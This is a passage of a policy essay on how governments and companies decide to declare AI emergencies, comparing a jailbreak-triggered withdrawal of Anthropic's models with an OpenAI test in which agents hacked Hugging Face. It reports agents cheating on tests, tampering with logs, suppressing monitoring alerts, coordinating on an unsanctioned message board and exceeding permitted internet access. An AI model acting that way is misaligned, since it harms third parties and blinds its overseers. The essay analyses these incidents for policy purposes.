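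Anthropic obviously wanted that result, but others shared its assessment. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic showed it to her. She concluded that the researchers had asked for the kind of help that software defenders need, and wrote "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a consistent security policy would have applied the same controls to GPT-5.5.

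This objection raises the threshold probability. In the running example, a needless withdrawal does 1 unit of harm and a necessary one avoids 9, so the threshold is 10%. If nine out of ten attackers could switch to another model, a necessary withdrawal of Fable would avoid only 0.9 units of harm, and the threshold would rise to 1/1.9, or about 53%.

In response, one official told Axios that other models weren't comparable threats because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. On this view, the flaws in Amazon's report mattered less than the possibility that a better version of the trick would unlock the rest of Mythos's abilities. The report was weak evidence that this could happen, since Anthropic said testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. But nobody could rule it out in an afternoon, and a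 withdrawal is easy to reverse, so taking Fable offline for a few days might have been right even if the risk was low.

The rest of the 18 days is harder to justify. Anthropic said on the first evening that other models could do the same thing, and government testers could probably have checked this within days. The company spent part of the time training a new filter to block Amazon's technique, although by its own account the technique gave hackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

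The government also gained from the settlement. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to major new models and to provide dedicated staff and computing power for government testing. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and there is no evidence that officials issued the order to obtain it. But officials and other AI companies now know that an order can produce such concessions. Kessler told the committee that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate voluntarily.

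### The earlier quarrel

In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American business. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. When the June order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

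The order was also hard to reconcile with the administration's stated policy in an executive order signed on 2 June, which had ruled out mandatory licences for advanced models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the department could have ended speculation about its motives by explaining the threat and saying whether other models posed it too.

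Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by saying Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Politics alone doesn't explain the order well. The administration had earlier approved the 111 organisations on Anthropic's list, and on 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It also restricted a rival. At the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 series first to a small group of partners, an arrangement Mayer Brown describes.

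The contract dispute probably still influenced the order. Officials who distrusted Anthropic had less reason to accept its assurance that the jailbreak was trivial, and they might have only made a request, not issued an order, if the company had been friendlier. This is an inference, because no public document records an official citing the dispute as a reason for the order.

### The response to OpenAI's breach

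OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The FBI declined to comment, Combs reported. On 31 July House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, partly because the company had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened.

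| | Anthropic, June | OpenAI, July |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A reported jailbreak with no known victim | A break-in at another company |
| Evidence | A tester's report, which experts disputed | Both companies' records, which both accepted |
| Danger when officials learned of it | Any Fable user could try the technique | Hugging Face had already stopped the attack |
| Models | On sale to the public | A released model and an internal prototype, tested with weakened safeguards |
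| Legal tool | Export controls | None that clearly fitted |
| First response | Export controls, which led to withdrawal | Monitoring |

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. In June officials feared that foreign hackers would misuse Fable, so export controls at least addressed their concern. In July the models attacked Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own test, and barring foreign customers would not have prevented that. The Commerce Department could have tried to extend its June reasoning, under which letting a foreign employee use a model counts as an export, but such an order would have kept OpenAI's foreign engineers away from the prototype without restraining the prototype. Rozenshtein had warned in June that this kind of control could exclude the researchers needed to fix a problem.

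Only one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available to customers, and withdrawing it would have done little about a failure of OpenAI's internal security. During the test, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in Sol's public version. OpenAI said the other, more capable model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release. The company deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the attack.

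These differences justify a different response, but not necessarily such a mild one. The July break-in was much stronger evidence of dangerous ability than Amazon's report, because the models had found unknown flaws and used them against a real company. In June an official had said that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. Applying that rule consistently would have required officials to find out how capable the prototype was and whether OpenAI could contain it. The public statement described only monitoring, though officials may have looked into both questions privately.

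By September the administration was making some requests of both companies. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes one, which officials said was meant to give them time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The government finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Without published criteria, it is hard for either company to show that officials treated it unfairly, or for officials to show that they were consistent.

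### The Senate hearing and the argument about China

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agent attacks on 30 September. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. Chris Painter, president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that around 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. He said the agents had also spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

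*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes senators' disagreement over whether stricter rules would help China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China didn't do the same. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China wouldn't pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let rogue AI agents operate unchecked in its economy.

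C, the loss from declaring an emergency needlessly, should include any loss of a technological lead. How much of a lead is lost depends on the emergency measure. A general pause in AI development might let a rival catch up, but taking one product off the market for two weeks need not stop its developer's research. An official who counts the loss from a long pause when considering a short suspension will set the threshold for declaring an emergency much too high.

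The June order suggests that worries about China can also push a government toward restricting a model. The administration wanted American companies to lead in AI, yet it shut down a leading American model partly because foreign adversaries might exploit it. Critics such as Gary Marcus replied that the order would help China by encouraging Chinese-born researchers to leave American laboratories. Both sides could therefore cite competition with China, but doing so settles little without an estimate of how much each option would help or hurt.

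### California and the European Union

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and of being a public nuisance, the legal term for interfering with rights a community shares. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

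That gap is the suit's most important allegation for anyone studying disclosure, but a count doesn't measure how serious the other incidents were. Some may have been lapses confined to OpenAI's network.

Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the July attack "entirely foreseeable". Hindsight may make the attack look more predictable than it was. However, Bonta has better grounds for this claim than most plaintiffs, because OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity to its agents two weeks earlier and let the test continue.

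According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces this problem and that California seemed to be singling it out. Anthropic had raised a similar objection in June. OpenAI also pointed to the technical reports it had published. But the lawsuit draws on the company's own disclosures, including its October announcement that some agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude that lawyers should review such disclosures before they are published.

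The suit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Courts may count violations differently, but the greater threat is that a judge could order the company to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the practices in question.

The European Union has moved more slowly and against both companies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that the EU's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applied, with some arguing that its research exemption covers tests like these. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could begin that month and lead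 to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

The EU's approach avoids two weaknesses of the June order, because it relies on a published law and gives the companies a chance to reply. But it would be too slow to help in an emergency that lasts a weekend. European officials also have a stake in the outcome, since they would like European businesses to depend less on American AI.

### A worked hypothetical

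Neither real case fully tests the incentives, because Trump had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's attack was over before officials heard of it. A harder test would involve a model the government depends on and a failure that is still spreading.

In a hypothetical case, millions of people and several federal agencies use a model to maintain their software. Payment systems begin to fail, first at a few banks and then at hospitals and benefit offices. Investigators think there is a 20% chance that the model is inserting the same fault wherever it works. The other likely explanation is a bad update from a different supplier. Suspending the model needlessly would do 1 unit of damage. If the model is responsible, suspending it now would avoid 9 units.

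The company would bear much of the damage from a suspension but little of the harm to strangers. If the government suspended the model, it would lose a useful tool, anger businesses, and receive only a fifth of the credit for any disaster avoided. The numbers below include blame and credit as well as money, so the company's and government's stakes need not add up to the public's.

| Who decides | Loss from a needless suspension | Gain from a necessary one | Threshold | Decision at 20% |
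|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone acting for the public | 1 | 9 | 10% | Suspend |
| The company | 0.6 | 0.45 | 57% | Wait |
| The government | 0.5 | 1.8 | 22% | Wait |
| The government, with a reward of 0.4 for acting | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4% | Suspend |

At 20%, suspending the model would benefit the public by 1 unit on average, but neither the company nor a government with no reward for acting would do it. The company would lose 0.39 units on average by suspending it, while the government would lose only 0.04. Any reward larger than 0.04 would change the government's decision, and a day of favourable headlines could be enough.

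With a reward of 0.4, the government correctly acts at 20% but also acts at 6%, when it shouldn't. The ideal reward in this example is 0.27, which sets the government's threshold at 10%, but nobody can adjust political rewards that precisely. An administration that dislikes the company might get a larger reward from suspending its model, while one that has praised the company as a national champion might get none. Two governments with identical evidence could therefore make opposite decisions about the same model.

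In a November securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, 18 days without any sales would cost it $3.3 billion. This is an upper bound on the revenue it lost in June, because its other models stayed on sale and its daily revenue was lower then.

Lost sales don't capture the order's effect on investors. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that in a bad scenario Anthropic would be worth about $627 billion 90 days later. After the government lifted the controls, FutureSearch raised this figure to about $720 billion but kept its middle estimate near $1.1 trillion, so the order mainly lowered the estimate for the bad scenario. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) identifies Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public as a reason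 for it to settle with the administration.

If the company's 0.6 units in the hypothetical equaled the $3.3 billion, one unit would be $5.5 billion, and the 9 units of avoidable harm would be about $50 billion. That is plausible for a failure spreading through banks and hospitals but far too high for a minor software fault. At a 20% probability, suspension benefits the public only if it would avoid more than four times the damage it does, or $22 billion here. An honest official who put the avoidable harm at $15 billion would leave the model running, and an outsider might wrongly accuse them of protecting the company.

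### When the cause is disputed

The probability in the hypothetical would be contested. The company would hold most of the records of what its model had done, and it would have a reason to emphasise the other supplier's update. If officials would act at a 22% chance that the model was the cause, the company could keep it on sale just by persuading them that the chance was 20% rather than 25%.

The company might also believe what it was saying. Its engineers would know of many earlier complaints that turned out to be unrelated to the model, and they might underestimate a fault unlike any they had seen. But the failures would occur in the systems of other organisations, such as banks and hospitals, which could supply some evidence of their own.

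Suspending the model may not show whether it caused the failures. If they stopped three days later, the model might have been causing them, or the other supplier might have corrected its update. If they continued, the model might have been harmless, or faults it had already inserted might still be doing damage. The company could call the suspension a false alarm in any of these cases. Officials could learn more by suspending the model at only some of the affected organisations and comparing them with the rest, but the rest would remain exposed if the suspicion was right.

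### Who gains from an alarm

Competitors can win customers if the government suspends a rival's model, so the fact that they have issued a warning is weaker evidence of a fault, though the warning may still be true. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a suspected fault is real. If a competitor would report it 80% of the time whether or not it was real, the competitor's report should leave their estimate at 20%. If an investor who would lose money from a suspension would report a real fault 80% of the time but a nonexistent one only 20% of the time, the investor's report should raise the estimate to 50%.

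Amazon was closer to the second case. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, according to an excerpted Fortune (2026) analysis. Amazon also builds its own AI models, so its interests were mixed, but it had more to lose than to gain by damaging Anthropic. Jassy may not have expected such a drastic response. He told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

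Amazon's motives would have mattered less if the government had thoroughly tested the company's report before acting, since anyone with access to Fable and GPT-5.5 could try the same requests on both. The other companies that called officials are a bigger problem because outsiders don't know their names and so can't tell whether they were worried customers, competitors or both.

The order may make such warnings rarer. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggested that AI companies would become less willing to discuss weaknesses with the government. Engineers at Amazon joked that their company had "snitched". The WHO has the same difficulty getting countries to report outbreaks.

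Campaigners for stricter AI laws can also gain from a crisis. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, speculated that people who fear that AI could destroy humanity might welcome the June order because it could slow development. In July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security halt a model that had escaped its developer's control. In September the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, seeking a court order against further intrusions rather than money.

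Timing alone is poor evidence of opportunism, because legislators pay attention to a danger after it has caused harm, and anyone with a serious proposal will offer it then. Senator Mark Warner had called for the National Security Agency to test powerful models before OpenAI disclosed the attack. It is more useful to check whether a proposal would have helped in the incident that its supporters cite. Warner's tests would have taken place before a model's public release, but OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. A kill switch would have been of little use during the attack, because neither OpenAI nor the government knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

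## Ways to change the incentives

In the running example, an official who takes all the blame for a needless declaration but gets only a fifth of the credit for a necessary one has a threshold of 36%, compared with 10% for the public. Telling officials to be braver does not change these numbers. Most of the reforms proposed since the 2014 Ebola epidemic are meant to change them, but some could push the threshold below 10%, so that officials declare too readily.

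### Lowering the price of an alarm

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel called WHO's delay in 2014 unjustifiable. In 2015 it pointed out that the Director-General could only declare a PHEIC or not declare one, and it recommended considering an intermediate level that would alert other governments earlier.

Adding an intermediate alert level can bring the first warning forward but delay the full declaration. Suppose a needless alert does 0.2 units of damage, compared with 1 for a needless declaration, and a necessary alert avoids 3 of the 9 units of harm. An official who gets a fifth of the credit gains 0.6 from a necessary alert, so will issue one once the probability that it is needed reaches 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. Some outbreaks that used to get no response would now get an alert. But the official would then compare a full declaration with an alert instead of with doing nothing. Moving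 from an alert to a declaration risks another 0.8 and gains another 1.2, which raises the threshold for a declaration from 36% to 40%.

WHO has never tried an alert level below the PHEIC, because the 2024 amendments only added one above it. Extra levels can go unused, as the bottom two colours of the American terror alert system did.

An intermediate level would have suited the June case. Officials had a disputed report and a tool that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. With a recognised alert, they could have warned the companies using Fable and tested the jailbreak while the model stayed on sale, perhaps with tighter limits on hacking requests. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), by Francesca Gomez and colleagues, proposes a similar system between countries, with separate categories for incidents that need international coordination, those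 that warrant only an alert, and those that need neither. China's guidelines for generative AI define four levels of severity, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues.

A declarer also has less to lose from a rating if no sanction follows automatically. Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold when meeting it required no pause, which fits this idea. Fukushima fits less well, since an INES rating triggers nothing and Japan still took a month to raise its rating to level 7. But a rating with no consequences protects nobody, and the declarer can use it as advertising.

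The Ebola panel asked a committee due to review the International Health Regulations to consider insurance that would reduce the economic damage to countries that report outbreaks. In the running example, repaying 80% of the official's loss after a false alarm lowers the threshold from 36% to 10%. Repaying all of it lowers the threshold to zero, so the official would report any rumour.

The World Bank launched a related scheme in 2017, the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. It included insurance that promised poor countries money for their response if an outbreak met numerical conditions. For Ebola, these included at least 20 deaths in a second country. The epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people but very few in Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing, although a separate cash fund did. The insurance paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only after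 the virus had spread around the world. A health minister deciding whether to report a first case could not have counted on the money.

Compensation makes less sense for AI than for disease outbreaks, because a developer builds the model it has to withdraw, whereas Guinea did not create Ebola. A guaranteed payment would weaken the developer's reason to make the model safe. Officials can reduce the company's loss more cheaply by promising a fast test and a prompt return to sale.

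The panel also asked the review committee to examine sanctions against governments that impose unjustified travel bans. Sanctions would reduce the harm a declaration does without requiring payments to anyone. But the governments that close their borders are the ones that would have to approve the sanctions. In 2026, Tedros could still only call the restrictions on Uganda unnecessary.

### Letting somebody else decide

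When officials have less at stake, the threshold at which they would declare an emergency should, in principle, be closer to the public's. Farkas and Kim's study of American floods supports this, because the political bias in damage assessments seemed much smaller when a career civil servant was in charge. But WHO's Emergency Committee, whose members have no mines or airlines to protect, advised three times against declaring an emergency over Ebola in eastern Congo, and WHO made its fastest declaration in 2026, before the committee had met. The members may still expect more criticism for a false alarm than thanks for a good warning.

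An official can also use a committee of experts to avoid responsibility for the decision. One safeguard is to ask the experts only for the probability that the emergency is real, publish their answer, and require a named official to decide by a deadline. Virologists and software engineers can estimate that probability better than a minister can, but they have no special authority to say how many lost jobs a given reduction in risk is worth.

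After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let in outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators spent a total of six days at the company, and that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. Their findings were embarrassing for the company. About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat on the test.

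But OpenAI influenced where they looked. Greenblatt wrote that OpenAI had defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, and the investigation focused mostly on that week. Ten days before that week began, there had been an alert, after which OpenAI's staff let the test continue. OpenAI itself disclosed the alert, so the choice of dates didn't conceal it, but the decision not to stop the test was probably the one that most needed an outsider's judgement.

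Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI complained that, as far as they knew, everyone who examined the attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports their proposal for a federal investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and can compel companies to hand over evidence. METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, also wants investigators to have more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says this would include running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. Without a legal right to that access, evaluators have their own incentive to downplay problems, because a company they embarrass may not invite them back. They can still have influence. Five days after METR criticised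 its risk report, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold.

Job security removes another personal risk, that of dismissal for an unwelcome finding. The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major hacks, but the board was not established by statute and had no power to demand evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, in the middle of an investigation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, contrasts the board with the NTSB, which Congress established by law and which has survived for about sixty years. The analysis also notes that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended protections against removal for agency officials. A fixed term therefore gives officials in the United States less protection than it once did.

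In June an independent tester with the right to publish could have tried Amazon's requests on both Fable and GPT-5.5. If Anthropic's account was right, the tester would have found within days that withdrawing Fable alone achieved little. Publishing this result might not have kept Fable online for the first weekend, but it would probably have shortened the 18-day withdrawal.

A fixed threshold can trigger a declaration without anyone having to decide, but people then argue about the measurement. Anthropic and METR disagreed over how to describe an estimate of 1.97 when the threshold was 2. Proposals for AI often base the threshold on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure in advance. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* warns that developers can structure their training to stay below such a limit, or improve a model later with techniques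 that use little computing power.

### Making silence riskier and honesty safer

Remedies that would fail on their own may work together. In the earlier example, a developer lost 1 unit by disclosing an incident and 2 units if somebody exposed a cover-up. Suppose the chance of exposure is 10%, so the developer loses 0.2 units on average by staying silent. If legal protection cut the loss from disclosure to 0.3, the developer would still stay silent. It would also stay silent if whistleblowers raised the chance of exposure to 20% but the loss from disclosure remained 1. With both changes, it would lose 0.4 on average by staying silent and 0.3 by disclosing, so it would disclose.

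A legal duty to report adds a penalty for not reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), which reviews reporting in nine American industries, cites a 2023 study by Kesari. The study found that making companies report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Complaints are an indirect measure, but the study suggests that reporting duties work and that companies look for gaps in them.

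The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would give AI developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including the loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that, before releasing a model, a developer write a structured argument that it does not threaten national security. The developer would then have 24 hours to report anything that weakened a claim in that argument.

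| Proposal | OpenAI's alert of 27 June | Amazon's jailbreak of Fable |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Probably reportable, depending on the meaning of "loss of control" | Probably not reportable |
| Ortega | Probably not reportable, because the proposal covers publicly released models | Reportable if it weakened a claim Anthropic had made |
| *Designing escalation criteria* | International coordination if OpenAI had lost control, otherwise perhaps an alert | An alert at most |

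If the alert of 27 June counted as a loss of control, a 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report it by 30 June, 11 days before the July attack. The deadline would not have sped up OpenAI's announcement of the attack itself, which seems to have come within about three days of the company learning of its role.

The report might still have achieved nothing. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill requires developers to supply only a few facts, gives the officials who receive them no power to demand more, and doesn't oblige anyone to act. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unread for a day and a half. But having to explain in writing why the agents' behaviour qualified might have made OpenAI's staff reconsider letting the test run.

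Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, give another reason not to wait for proof of harm. A developer may be the first to see that someone has stolen a model but be unable to see what the thief does with it. If the rules required confirmed harm, the developer would report the theft only when it was too late to intervene. They also warn that, during a crisis, staff can't easily apply legal tests such as whether an event infringed fundamental rights.

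Ortega's proposal would have changed how the government heard about the jailbreak in June. Anthropic would have had to report the finding if it weakened a claim about Fable, and could have explained in the same message that other models did the same thing. But people find new jailbreaks all the time, so officials might receive a great many reports. A developer could also avoid reporting by claiming very little, unless officials could reject vague arguments.

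*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends a narrow legal duty to report severe events and a voluntary channel for the rest, because a broad duty could lead to over-reporting that buries the important reports. The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, had a budget of only $10 million in 2024. The paper also notes that incident counts mean little without figures on how heavily people use a model. California's complaint that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 incidents has this weakness.

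A narrow duty wouldn't cover most near misses, but confidential reporting can help reveal them. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, American pilots and other aviation workers send reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim write that the system has received more than two million reports since 1975, including information that no other source provided.

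American railways copied the system, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Most AI developers could easily stay out too, because they compete fiercely and share little about their models. There are only a handful of leading companies, so readers could often guess which one had sent an anonymous report. An engineer might still report a lapse like the one on 27 June even if the company's lawyers could not, but would need to trust that managers wouldn't work out who had written it.

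Fear of lawsuits is a common reason for not reporting incidents. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The EU's code of practice for AI, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a company may want immunity more than it wants to help others learn, so protection should cover the report and not the conduct. If it covered the conduct too, OpenAI could have escaped liability for the attack on Hugging Face by reporting it promptly.

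In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, one critic, Thierer, worries that mandatory reports would invite litigation and produce little useful information. Jeanmarie of the Future Society replies that a well-designed system would lower the risk of litigation. Both could be right about different companies, because reports could help careful developers defend themselves in court but provide damaging evidence against careless ones. Careless developers therefore have the most reason to stop writing things down. Wei and Heim note that some firms keep less documentation when they expect opponents to use it in court.

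Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason not to publish every report, but a weaker reason not to send the reports to an agency that must keep them confidential. Arnold and Llerena would protect some of this information by law. The public would then have to trust the agency, which may also prefer to keep quiet. Wei and Heim warn that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could reflect badly on them, so there is one advantage in having a body like NASA collect the reports instead.

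Whistleblower protection raises the chance of exposure even if the company doesn't cooperate. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) recommends it, along with mandatory reporting. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act included whistleblower protection, but the bill does not, so an employee could use the bill's confidential channel and then lose their job. Protection might have helped in July, since an internal team at OpenAI had seen agents using the internet without permission weeks before the attack. But the staff on call in June apparently thought the test could safely continue, and people don't blow the whistle on something that doesn't alarm them. Protection would not have affected the June order, because Amazon had already told both Anthropic and the government.

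### Restraining officials who declare too readily

An official who must publish reasons finds it harder to benefit politically from a weak case. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained that the June order rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold, which made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attack on a disliked company. Even if describing the jailbreak would have helped hackers, officials could have kept the technique secret and still said how serious they thought it was and whether other models had the same weakness.

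Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines such a risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Officials would have struggled to justify that finding with Amazon's report, so the requirement would probably have prevented the June order or turned it into a request. The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a leading model because of catastrophic risk. Officials might try to avoid the requirement by describing the same worry as an espionage concern.

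However, the bill sets the same high standard for a short suspension as for a long one. Taking a model offline for a few days does so little damage that officials should sometimes do it when the chance of a catastrophe is only about 1%, which nobody could honestly call imminent. A check designed to stop political abuse could therefore cause the kind of delay that followed the second 737 MAX crash. Officials could avoid this by requiring only modest evidence for the first few days and much stronger evidence after that.

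The James Madison Institute argues that any point at which government can block a model will eventually become a political tool. That is a serious objection to creating a new power, but officials can still be tempted to use existing powers if those are left vague. Anthropic's models went offline under export-control laws written for other purposes.

When alarms expire automatically, officials have to justify renewing them rather than ending them, as with the alerts that replaced the American colour codes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a fresh finding. These limits would not have affected the June controls, which lasted only 18 days, but a one-week limit might have.

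Renewal can also become a habit. American national emergencies expire after a year unless the president extends them. For more than four decades, presidents of both parties have extended the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Legislatures are not always an effective check either. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override the veto.

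Courts have more independence but are often too slow. The government lifted the June controls before any court had settled whether they were legal, although Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing system with no basis in law. The FRONTIER Act would require a fast hearing at which the government had to prove its case. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that emergency powers over AI have triggers defined in advance, judicial limits and strict transparency.

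### Judging decisions fairly afterwards

A fair review can reduce the blame an official faces for a false alarm that was the right decision at the time. If a review cut the expected blame from 1 to 0.2, the threshold would again fall from 36% to 10%. The Ebola panel listed earlier criticism of WHO over the 2009 influenza pandemic among the causes of the delay in 2014. The panel did not estimate how much this criticism mattered, but its finding supports the suspicion that officials remember how critics treated the last alarm.

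*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends a permanent way to review AI incidents and learn from them. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome won't be enough, because a warning about hindsight made no difference to the jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment. It may work better to have officials record, on the day they decide, their estimate of the probability, the losses they expect and the evidence that would change their minds. Reviewers could then judge the decision from that record without learning what happened next. This is impossible for an accident as famous as Fukushima, but it could work for most of the 80 or so incidents that California says OpenAI acknowledged.

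Such a review should include alerts that nobody acted on, since a board that examines only disasters will find a missed warning nearly every time. Officials who expect a review may also try to protect themselves on the record by exaggerating their doubts or listing every possible danger. Comparing their estimates with outcomes over many cases would expose some of this. If an official gave each of many dangers a 20% chance and only 2% of them turned out to be real, the official either judged poorly or inflated the numbers.

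A review board can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) told lawmakers that a bill responding to a deadly midair collision near Washington left out many of the board's recommendations, including a requirement for collision-warning technology.
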